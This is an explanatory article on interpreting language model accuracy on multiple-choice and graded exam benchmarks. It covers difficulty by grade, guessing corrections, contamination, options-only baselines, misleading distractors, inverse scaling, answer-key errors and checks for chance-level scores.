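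Percentiles are calculated separately for each grade, so they can't be compared directly across grades. A model at the 96th percentile in grade 12 has far more ability than one at the 96th percentile in grade 4, because it is being compared with older students. Raw accuracy doesn't isolate ability either, because it also depends on how hard the exam board chose to make each paper.

### Polish exams where the higher level was not harder

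*LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) collects almost 19,000 four-option items from Polish national exams. The items come from exams that pupils sit at about 15, the high-school exam at about 19, and vocational exams. The table shows four models' average accuracy in percent on exams from 2015 to 2023, with chance-corrected accuracy in brackets.

| Test-taker | Junior high, mathematics | Grade 8, mathematics | High school, mathematics | High school, biology |
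|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, 123B | 43.6 (25) | 41.6 (22) | 43.8 (25) | 77.2 (70) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.8 (13) | 39.9 (20) | 40.2 (20) | 74.1 (65) |
| Bielik 11B | 32.3 (10) | 38.1 (18) | 31.0 (8) | 60.3 (47) |
| Gemma 7B | 28.1 (4) | 25.3 (0) | 25.4 (1) | 47.8 (30) |
| Students | 47.8 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 35.7 |

In mathematics, the students' average was 15 to 17 points lower in high school than on the earlier exams. The models' scores did not fall consistently. Mistral Large scored about the same at every level, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better in high school than in junior high. The students also answered open questions, which the models did not, so their scores are not directly comparable. The change between levels is still informative unless the open questions account for all of the students' drop.

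Small samples could hide a modest fall in accuracy. The whole collection has only 365 mathematics items, so differences of a few points between levels mean little. Results for single years vary even more. Mistral Large scored 55% on the 2018 junior-high mathematics exam and 30% on the 2019 exam.

Comparing accuracy across grades requires keeping the subject fixed, because otherwise a change in the subject mix will look like a change in difficulty. Mistral Large scored 43.6% on the junior-high exams and 60.8% on the high-school exams, but the junior-high questions are all mathematics, while the high-school score also covers biology and physics. The model did worst on questions that involve calculation, whatever the level.

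### Mathematics by grade, level and number of steps

On mathematics tests with clearly graded problems, accuracy usually falls steadily as difficulty rises. *CMATH* (2023) tested models on Chinese elementary-school problems. Every model's accuracy declined from grade 1 to grade 6, and only GPT-4 exceeded 60% in every grade. ChatGLM2-6B exceeded 60% in grades 1 and 2, but Chinese-Alpaca-33B did not do so even in grade 1, although it has more than five times as many parameters.

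Two years later, *BanglaMATH* (2025) found the same downward pattern from grade 6 to grade 8 on word problems in Bangla. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 80% in all three grades. Grok 3 scored above 70% in grades 6 and 7 but not in grade 8, and GPT-4 scored below 70% in all three. The language may partly explain GPT-4's low scores. On *M3Exam*, a collection of 12,317 exam questions in nine languages and from three school levels, GPT-4 did poorly in languages that have little training text or use a non-Latin script. A grade-6 question in one language can therefore be harder for a model than a grade-8 question in another.

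Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured three models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. Both are free-response tests, so the chance score is close to zero. The average results, in percent, were:

| Test | Easiest group | Hardest group |
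|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 (1 or 2 steps) | 66.7 (7 or more steps) |
| MATH | 67.1 (level 1) | 17.9 (level 5) |

School subject affected accuracy about as much as difficulty level did. On MATH, the models' accuracy fell roughly in the order American schools teach the subjects, from 60% on prealgebra and 59% on algebra to 25% on intermediate algebra and 16% on precalculus.

For these figures, Galeone and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both correct and valid JSON, a data format that other software can read. Qwen 2.5 7B got 69% of MATH problems right when it could answer freely, but only 34% of its answers in the main experiment were both correct and valid JSON. If formatting errors were equally common at every level, they would lower all the scores in proportion, and the level 1 score would still be 3.7 times the level 5 score. But mathematical notation such as fractions and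 roots caused many of the errors, and it is probably more common in answers to hard problems. The table may therefore exaggerate how much the models' mathematical accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

Accuracy on GSM8K falls about as much as one would expect if errors build up from step to step. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ would then solve a share $p^n$ of the problems with $n$ steps. An accuracy of 91.2% on problems with one or two steps implies that $p$ is about 94%. With that value, the model would solve 61% to 65% of problems with seven or eight steps, close to the 66.7% in the table.

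### Accuracy that falls all the way to chance

School exams rarely show how far accuracy can fall, because each exam covers a limited range of difficulty. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated puzzles whose difficulty they could control much more precisely. In each puzzle, the model gets a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and must decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes x, and B becomes y. Starting from S, these rules can produce "x y" but not "y x". The puzzles used 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules for combining parts and strings of up to 50 symbols.

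The answer is always yes or no, so the chance score is 50%. Petty and colleagues averaged the accuracy on "yes" puzzles and on "no" puzzles, which means that a model that always says yes also gets 50%. They ran eight models in April and May 2025:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 | 8 |
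| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9 | −4 |

The three small open models scored at chance overall. Some of the others were highly accurate on small grammars, but their accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of rules doubled. Near 500 rules, every model scored at or below chance. Accuracy also dropped quickly as the strings got longer, most steeply between 5 and 15 symbols.

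Compounding errors are only part of the explanation. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models by whether the model tried to derive the string from the rules, or prove that this was impossible, or instead relied on a shortcut such as judging by the string's length. The models mostly worked from the rules on short strings and mostly used shortcuts on long ones. As strings got longer, the amount of text the models wrote peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then declined, even though longer strings need much more work.

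A model that scores at chance may therefore have stopped using a method it could carry out on easier puzzles. A model can also score at chance without picking at random. On strings of 50 symbols, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes almost every time, while GPT-4.1 usually answered no.

Petty and colleagues also trained the two Gemma models on puzzles with the correct answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This makes it less likely that the models simply misunderstood the instructions. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so current ones may stay above chance on larger grammars. Still, the results show that a model can do well on easy versions of a task and no better than chance on harder ones.

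### How model size and difficulty interact

The calculation with solution steps also shows why larger models lead by more on some questions than on others. If a model guesses uniformly whenever it makes a mistake along the way, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test is

$$\text{accuracy}=p^n+(1-p^n)\,c$$

where $c$ is the chance score. The table gives the result, in percent, for three imaginary models on a four-option test.

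| Probability of getting a step right | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 43 | 29 | 25 |
| 90% | 93 | 74 | 57 | 39 |
| 99% | 99 | 97 | 94 | 89 |

The weakest model's accuracy falls to chance at about 16 steps, while the strongest model's hardly seems to fall as steps are added. The middle model leads the weakest by 15 points on one-step questions, 31 on four-step questions and 14 on sixteen-step questions. A test that is very easy or very hard for both models being compared will therefore understate the effect of size.

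The two Llama 3.1 models on the US mathematics items fit the left-hand side of this table, since the gap between them grows from grade 4 to grade 12. Neither model came near chance, so these items were not hard enough to show the gap shrinking again. The Polish exams come closer to being hard enough. In mathematics, Gemma 7B's results are flat from grade 8 to high school because it was already at chance on the grade-8 exam and could not fall further. Mistral Large's results are also flat, but at 25% after correction it had plenty of room to fall.

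The grade at which accuracy falls to chance varies by subject and among models of similar size. Gemma 7B was at chance in high-school mathematics but scored 30% in high-school biology after correction for guessing. The slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B scored about 51% after the same correction on US twelfth-grade mathematics, assuming four options per item. The two mathematics exams differ in language, content and answer format, and the two models were trained differently, so size explains little of the difference in scores.

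On the Polish collection, overall scores rose with size within the Llama 2 family, from 28.0% with 7 billion parameters to 33.9% with 13 billion and 46.4% with 70 billion (4%, 12% and 29% after correction for guessing). Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters generally scored about 25%, which is chance level, although Qwen2-1.5B reached 34.2%. Jassem and colleagues labelled the answer options with letters, as MMLU does. Many small base models cannot use this format, so some of the chance-level scores may reflect the format more than the difficulty of the exams.

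Strong models show no decline with grade because they answer nearly everything correctly. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions in free-response form. The table shows some of the scores in percent, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

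| Model | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 96 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 83 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 78 |

The two smallest models lost 2 points each, which could be chance, and Gemma 3 27B gained 4. The type of question made more difference than the school level. In high-school science, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on questions that tested recall and 75% on questions that required applying an idea. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99% on recall and 97% on application.

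The way Schroeder and colleagues made the test probably raised these scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers, and three other models judged them. Schroeder and colleagues dropped any question on which the judges disagreed, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, then came first on the test. A former science teacher reviewed some of the questions and found that not all of them matched the school standards. The lack of a gap between the two levels is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests.

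Questions written for specialists can still separate models that all do well in school subjects, though not for long. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4's early score on GPQA from 39% to 19%, and lowers the scores of the 2026 open models from 76%–91% to 68%–88%. A weak model's accuracy may start to fall toward chance on mathematics questions from the middle grades of school, but these newer models score well above chance even on GPQA.

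### Old exam questions in training data

All these comparisons assume that the model has to work out the answers rather than recall them. But many exams are on the web, sometimes with their answer keys, and a model may have seen them during training, which researchers call *contamination*. Hase and colleagues could not rule out contamination for any of their four tests, and they suspected that Qwen-72B, another model they tried, had trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning.

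Contamination can change how steeply scores fall with difficulty, as well as the scores themselves. Suppose a model would score 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones without having seen any of them. The table shows its scores if it has memorized the answers to 30% of the items in one or both groups and its accuracy on the rest is unchanged.

| Memorized items | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
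| None | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| 30% of both groups | 93% | 58% | 35 points |
| 30% of the hard group only | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| 30% of the easy group only | 93% | 40% | 53 points |

If the model has memorized answers to equal shares of the easy and hard questions, its accuracy appears to fall less with difficulty, because it would otherwise have missed more of the hard ones. Final exams and university entrance exams may also be discussed online more than tests for younger children, which would flatten the results by grade even more. Correcting for guessing does not remove this effect, since memorized answers are still treated as known. On a four-option test, the corrected score on the hard questions would be 44%, although the model could answer only 20% of them without memorization or guessing.

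Contamination explains low scores less well. A model that had memorized many of the right answers should score above chance, unless it could not give them in the required format. Gemma 7B's 25% in Polish high-school mathematics is therefore no evidence that it had memorized those exams, even though they were online before its release.

Jassem and colleagues recommend comparing a model's accuracy on exams published before and after its release. Their collection records the publication dates needed to do this, but the exams in their comparison with students end in 2023 and the four models tested came out in 2024, so the check would need newer exams. It would also need many exams, because even a large drop after a model's release could just as easily come from a harder paper. Mistral Large's accuracy fell 25 points between the 2018 and 2019 junior-high papers, and its release date can't explain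 that drop because both papers were already several years old when the model came out.

Running an older and a newer model on the same exams would help distinguish memorization from difficulty. If an exam came out between their releases and only the older model does unusually badly on it, the newer one may have memorized it. If both do badly, the exam is probably hard.

Writing new questions is a more direct solution. *RELIC* generates its grammars at random, with so many possible combinations of grammar and string that a model is extremely unlikely to have seen a particular puzzle before. Accuracy still fell steeply under controlled increases in difficulty, and strong models could fall to chance. Schroeder and colleagues also used newly generated science questions, although Claude may have reproduced some familiar textbook ones. The best models answered about 98% of them correctly, so strong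 models can do very well on school science without having seen the exact exam paper.

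## How answer options push a score above or below chance

The answer options can push a model's accuracy above or below chance on questions it cannot solve, even when the questions are newly written and it cannot recall the answers. It does better than random guessing if it can rule out options that make no sense, and worse if one of the distractors matches a mistake it tends to make.

### Ruling out options

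A model that correctly rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two gets 50% of such questions right without knowing any of the answers. If it rules out $r$ distractors from $k$ options, its probability of guessing correctly is $1/(k-r)$. A model that rules out two distractors on a quarter of four-option items, one on half of them and none on the rest will score about 35% on average. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 14%, as if the model knew about one answer in seven.

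Eliminating options raises a model's expected score only if the model keeps the right answer more often than it would by chance. A model that drops two of four options at random keeps the right answer half the time, so if it then guesses between the remaining two, its expected score is still 25%. If it drops the right answer more than half the time, its expected score falls below chance.

The wording of the options can also push a score above chance. Exam writers may add qualifications to the correct option so that nobody can dispute it, which makes it longer than the others. If the longest option were correct on 40% of the items, a program that always picked that option would score 40%.

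In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) measured how much the options help in total. They gave twelve models 2,576 four-option medical exam questions, first with the options and then without. Another model judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Random guessing explains only a small part of this drop, because correcting 82.3% for guessing still leaves 76%. The rest probably comes from eliminating options and from recognizing answers that the models would not have produced. Some questions may also be too vague to answer without their options.

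The options also made model size look less important. On average, the larger model from each company scored 10.1 points higher than the smaller one with the options and 13.4 points higher without them.

### Answering without the question

Testing models without the question shows how much the answer options alone can raise a score. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options of items from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, after a few worked examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Larger Llama 2 models did better without the question, so part of the gain from model size on an ordinary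 test may come from better use of the options.

In a later study, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve newer models on 1,000 items per test. The table shows some of the options-only scores, in percent. About 95% of random guessers would score between 22% and 28%.

| Model | ARC, immediate answer | ARC, written reasoning | MMLU, immediate answer | MMLU, written reasoning |
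|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

GPT-5 had the highest ARC score, at 55.7%. Longer reasoning hardly helped, which suggests that the models find most of the clues quickly.

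Some of these clues have nothing to do with science. One ARC item asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

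In other cases, the models inferred the likely question from the answer options. When they chose the right ARC option, the question they guessed had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong option. This takes some knowledge of science, so a high options-only score does not always mean an item is badly written.

Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the test questions. In the 2024 study, the small model Phi-2 was given four answer options that were ways of comparing two people, such as by their genes or their handwriting. It produced the original question, which asked whether the two people are related, with only one word changed. Balepur and colleagues tested for memorized answers by showing the questions with four blank options, or with the correct answer written next to all four letters. Only a model that had memorized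 the correct letter could do well, and accuracy was close to the baseline almost every time. However, this test would not detect a model that had memorized the question and its options but not the correct letter.

Training a model on options alone uncovers more clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without the question, then tested it on items left out of this training.

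| Test | Chance score | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 11% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has a much lower chance score than MMLU, but its options reveal more about the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the cause is the distractors GPT-4-Turbo wrote for it, which may differ in style from the original options. Removing such clues is difficult. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag made by other researchers, than on the original. But after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than on HellaSwag.

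A model may not use every clue that training can uncover. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models only the options and let them reason in writing. After correction for the number of options, all but two scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Models trained to reason beat the others by about 13 points on average across the tests. Their lead fell to 5 points when "none of the above" replaced one option in each item, partly because these models chose it 56% of the time although it was correct only 25% of the time.

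Subtracting an options-only score from the ordinary score can mislead, because a model may answer the same item correctly in both conditions for different reasons. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models are much more accurate on the items they can answer from the options alone. Clues in the options may explain this, or those items may just be easier. The comparison is most informative when the two scores are close. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, so those scores are weak evidence that they could solve the questions. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned in writing.

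### A question-blind baseline and shuffled questions

In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) used two controls to check whether a system was using the questions to choose its answers. The questions come from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. The system uses a language model to turn a question and each option into lists of numbers. Two small trained networks then convert these lists so they can be compared, and the system picks the option closest to the question.

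The first control is a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often the correct answer in the training data. Almost two-thirds of the training items share their correct answer with another item, so a drug or organ that was correct before is more likely to be correct again. This baseline scored 28.1% on 3,842 test items. Random guessing would average 25.0%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference is too large to be luck. The best trained system scored 46.0%, about 18 points above the baseline.

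The second control pairs each question with the options of a different question. A system that picks options because they are often correct still has that advantage after the swap, but the accuracy of one that relies on matching the options to the question should fall to chance. Accuracy after the swap averaged 24.2% across 44 versions of the system, and none scored above 26.7%. Most of what these systems had learned therefore depended on having the right question.

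Swapping the question while keeping the options is less suitable for a large chatbot that is given all the options at once. The model may detect the mismatch and infer the original question from the options. Its score could then stay above chance even if it normally uses every question to choose its answer.

### Distractors that attract models

Exam writers often choose distractors that match common mistakes. One MMLU item asks how many problems a student can miss on a 35-problem test and still reach the 80% pass mark. The answer is 7. The distractors include 28, the number the student must get right, and 35, which appears in the question. Pythia-1B gave each of these two distractors a probability of about a third and gave the correct answer 8%. A model this small probably did not do the calculation, but the distractors still lowered the probability it gave the correct answer.

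If a model knows a share $K$ of the answers, picks an attractive distractor on a share $T$ of the items and guesses uniformly on the rest, its accuracy is

$$a=K+(1-K-T)\,c$$

where $c$ is the chance score. A model that knows 10% of the answers on a four-option test and falls for distractors on half the items scores 20%. One that knows 20% and falls for distractors on 60% scores exactly 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing and guesses.

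Choosing items because a program failed them also produces scores below chance. The two programs used to select ARC's Challenge Set score close to zero on it because it contains only questions they both failed, and a similar program can score below chance by repeating some of their wrong answers. If the retrieval system that Clark and colleagues tested repeated the earlier wrong choice on 19% of the items and guessed on the rest, it would score 0.81 × 25%, or about 20%, which is close to its actual score. A language model can also score below chance on any test whose developers removed the items that similar models could answer.

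### When larger models do worse

*Inverse scaling* means that performance falls as models get larger. It can happen when a model has learned enough to be misled by a question but not enough to answer it. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) discusses an MMLU item that asks where heat does *not* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The table shows the average probability that models with relatively little training compute gave to each option.

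| Option | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Hot to cold, ever | 24% |
| Cold to hot, ever | 29% |
| Hot to cold without external energy | 29% |
| Cold to hot without external energy (correct) | 18% |

A very weak model, which cannot use the sentence, would give each option about 25%. A somewhat stronger model may have learned that heat flows from hot to cold by itself but fail to account for the "not", and so favor the third option. A model that handles both the physics and the negation correctly would choose the fourth. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because the second option was as popular as the third even though it gives the right direction.

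Wu and Lo cite earlier research on NeQA, a test that adds a negation to ordinary science questions. Accuracy started near chance and fell as models grew, because the larger models answered as if the negation weren't there. On some tasks of this kind, even larger models scored higher, so accuracy plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve.

Another MMLU item shows the fall and rise in three Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. The question is what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, and the correct answer is "None of these". The table shows each option's share of the probability.

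| Model size | Frequency | Wavelength | All of these | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| 160 million | 57% | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| 1 billion | 21% | 34% | 27% | 18% |

The 160-million-parameter model was the most confident and the furthest from the correct answer. All three models would get the item wrong, so their accuracy does not show the recovery.

Mantha's medical results also suggest that the accuracy gap between questions with and without negation widens as models improve. On questions without words such as "not" or "except", the final systems scored 42.8%, 44.1% and 48.7% with language models of 0.8, 3.7 and 8.2 billion parameters. On questions with such words, they scored 37.5%, 35.8% and 34.9%. Only about 760 questions contain these words, so the small decline could be chance. The models also come from different families, so size may not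 be the cause.

### When easy and hard items cancel out

Wu and Lo argue that opposite trends on easy and hard items can keep a test's overall score flat. They tested 56 open models, including the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen families, and compared them by training compute instead of model size. They first located by eye the point where overall accuracy starts to climb, which is about 3 × 10²² operations on MMLU. Then they proceeded as follows:

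1. For each item and model, they took the correct option's share of the probability that the model gave to the listed options, and scored it as $-(1-\text{share})^2$. The score is 0 for complete confidence in the right answer, −1 for none, and −0.56 if the model gives four options equal probability.
2. They defined an item's difficulty by its average score over the models below the take-off point.
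3. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 items by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups.
4. They plotted each group's average score against training compute for all the models.

On the hardest items, scores fell as compute increased and later rose. On the easiest, they rose, dipped and then rose again. The easy items began their second rise at roughly the point where overall accuracy took off. Before that, the opposite trends largely cancelled out. These invented accuracies show how this could look on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard items:

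| Model | Easy items | Hard items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Small | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| Medium | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Large | 62% | 34% | 48% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the first three models were all guessing.

Wu and Lo found versions of the pattern on MMLU and five tests from BIG-Bench, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. For the hard items, they suggest that models first learn a misleading shortcut, such as ignoring a negation. For the easy items, they point to *double descent*, in which somewhat larger models do worse because they fit noise in their training data, and much larger models improve again.

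The pattern does not appear on every test or with every measure. On ARC, HellaSwag and a story-understanding test, most groups of items improved steadily with compute, though the easiest and hardest groups on ARC and HellaSwag stayed flat. When Wu and Lo grouped and scored items by plain accuracy, the easiest group still rose, dipped and rose again, but the hardest groups dropped to near zero and did not clearly recover. On the arithmetic and Persian tests, the falls disappeared when they used the correct option's raw probability instead of its share. This suggests that scores fell on those tests because the distractors gained probability, not because the models became less likely to produce the right answer.

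How the items were grouped may also explain part of the pattern. The scores of models below the take-off point determine which items count as hard, so mistakes these models share automatically lower their scores on those items. Scores would then appear to recover in more advanced models that make different mistakes. ARC and HellaSwag don't show a similar pattern, which suggests that the grouping is not the whole explanation. A stricter test would use half of the models to group the items and the other half to draw the curves.

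Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast when a flat score would start to rise. Using only models below that point, they fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, then averaged the two. This predicted the rise on MMLU, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they used a parabola for the hard questions, and a parabola that falls and then levels off must rise afterward. More flexible curves for those questions forecast poorly, so the success depended partly on assuming the right shape.

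### Wrong answers that models share

When several models miss the same items, which wrong answers they choose shows whether they were guessing independently. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared twelve models on 3,076 items, including 500 three-option items from PubMedQA, a test on medical research abstracts. All twelve answered the same 1,448 items correctly and missed the same 107. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer.

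Suppose that twelve models miss a four-option item and each picks one of the three distractors at random. The probability that at least eight of them pick the same one is

$$3\sum_{j=8}^{12}\binom{12}{j}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^j\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{12-j}\approx 5.6\%$$

With three options there are only two wrong answers, and the probability is 39%. Of the 107 items, 65 have four options and 42 have three, so independent guessing would produce about 20 items with this much agreement. The actual number was 94. Something in the items, or something the models have in common, must have led the models to the same answers.

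Models may choose the same answer that is marked wrong because they share a misconception, since they learn from overlapping web text, or because the answer key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal found items whose options contained typos, and others where the most natural reading led to the models' answer. One PubMedQA item asks whether a common disability scale is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients fare. The keyed answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Other PubMedQA items depended on whether a qualified research finding should count as "yes" or "maybe".

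A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, also checked the keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107 items that every model missed, compared with 60 of the 445 on which the four best models disagreed. No clinician settled these cases, and Claude may make the same errors as the other models, so the count of 65 is only a rough estimate. Specialists who answered the items without seeing the key could provide better evidence.

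Errors in the answer key matter most on tests made of hard items. They may affect only a few percent of the items in a large test, but an evaluator who selects the items that strong models miss will collect many of the affected ones. A model that picks the correct answer to such an item is marked wrong, so a strong model can score below chance on the selected items, while random guessing still averages 25%.

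## What a chance-level score on hard questions shows

If a model answers 50 of 200 hard four-option items correctly, its score is exactly the 25% expected from guessing, but it may not have been guessing. A faulty answer key is one possible explanation, and there are at least six others. The table lists each explanation with a result that would point to it.

| Explanation | Result that would point to it |
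|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge or skill | It does well on easier items in the same format but stays at chance on these items whatever else changes |
| It cannot use the answer format | It fails easy items too, and improves in another format or after a little training |
| It always picks one letter | One letter accounts for nearly all 200 answers |
| It knows some answers and is misled on other items | When the options change places, it keeps choosing the same right answer on some items and the same wrong answer on others |
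| The key is wrong or the items are ambiguous | Experts who have not seen the key disagree with it |
| It had no room to reason in writing | Its score rises when it can write before answering |
| The test is too small to show a modest ability | With more items of the same kind, the score settles above 25% |

A chance-level score on the 200 items doesn't by itself rule out a modest ability. The 95% interval for the model's true accuracy runs from 19% to 31%, and a model needs a true accuracy of about 33% to have an 80% chance of scoring significantly above chance.

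Several explanations can also be true at once. If a model knows 10% of the answers, falls for a distractor on 30% of the items and guesses among four options on the other 60%, its expected score is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 25%. On a 200-item test, it gets 20 items right through knowledge and, on average, 30 by luck. Compared with guessing, knowing an answer gains three quarters of a mark and being misled loses a quarter, so three misleading items cancel one known answer. With ten options, nine misleading items cancel one known answer. At the extreme, a model that knows a quarter of the answers and is misled on all the other items also scores 25%.

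### Unreadable replies and letter counts

The easiest checks use replies the evaluator already has. If the model answered in writing, the evaluator can count the replies in which the marking program found no answer. If the model got 50 of 200 items right and 80 replies had no answer the program could find, it got 50 of the other 120 right, or 42%, which is far above chance.

*MHGraphBench* (2026) raises a similar concern about its two-option questions on mental health. It reports that several weaker models scored close to 50% on them but did poorly on its other tasks. The near-50% scores could reflect weak ability, a preference for one answer, or a failure to reply with just a letter.

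The next step is to count how often the model chose each letter. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* compares these counts with a chi-square test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the letters. With 200 answers and four letters, the expected count is 50 each, and a total above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. Counts of 56, 49, 51 and 44 give 1.5, which is no sign of a preference, while counts of 70, 50, 45 and 35 give 13, which is significant.

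Small models often have much stronger preferences. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that GPT-2 was right almost every time the answer was A and almost never otherwise. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), 13 models seemed to favor the answer "Yes", but shuffling the options showed that 11 of them favored the letter A. The preference may arise because "A" is a common word in English. When *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the label B with I, small models favored I instead.

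A model's preference for one answer letter can hide some of its ability, though it does not explain every low score. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on 3,132 questions about the regions of France. Each question has five options, so the chance score is 20%. Without worked examples, Claire-Mistral-7B chose A 55% of the time and scored 48%. With one example, it chose A 18% of the time and scored 58%.

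Claire-7B, by contrast, chose D on 56% of the questions and A on 35%, and scored 22%. With one worked example in the prompt, it chose C most often but still scored only 21%. One of the five options is always "I don't know", in a random position. After one example, Claire-7B chose that option on 21% of the questions, close to the 20% expected if it picked letters without using the text beside them. Its letter preference is therefore probably a symptom of failing the task, and removing it would not improve its score.

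### Repeating the test with the options reordered

If the letter counts in the 200-item case are even, the evaluator can rerun the test with the options in a new random order each time, for ten runs in all. The table shows the expected results for three hypothetical models that all score 25%.

| Model | Same letter in two runs | Same option text in two runs | Items right in all ten runs | Items never right |
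|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 25% | 25% | 0 | 11 |
| Always answers A | 100% | 25% | 0 | 11 |
| Knows 10%, misled on 30%, guesses on 60% | 25% | 55% | 20 | 67 |

The third model's choices clearly depend on what the options say, although its total score is the same as a guesser's.

Comparing accuracy before and after shuffling would miss these differences. The LSAT study makes that comparison with McNemar's test, which checks whether more items changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model that always answers A would lose about 38 right answers and gain about 38, so the test would show no significant change. The comparison is more useful for models above chance. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), shuffling lowered the MMLU score of every model tested.

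Cavalin and colleagues treat the items a model gets right in every trial as its real knowledge. They then scale down its ordinary accuracy $a$ according to the gap between $a$ and the share of always-right items, $a_{\text{all}}$:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy}=a\times\bigl(1-(a-a_{\text{all}})\bigr)$$

Adjusted accuracy does not help much at chance level, where the guesser gets 19% and the third model gets 21%. The share of items answered correctly every time separates them much better, at 0% for the guesser and 10% for the model.

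Even consistently correct answers may not reflect knowledge. Suppose a model always picks the longest option on 80 items, where length is unrelated to the right answer, and guesses on the other 120. It will be right every time on about 20 of the 80 and wrong every time on about 60, like the third model in the table. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator can ask the 20 always-right questions without any options. A model with the relevant knowledge should still produce many of the answers, but one that selects by length will have no options to compare. If the model being tested answers 15 of the 20 correctly this way, its original answers to those 15 very probably reflected knowledge.

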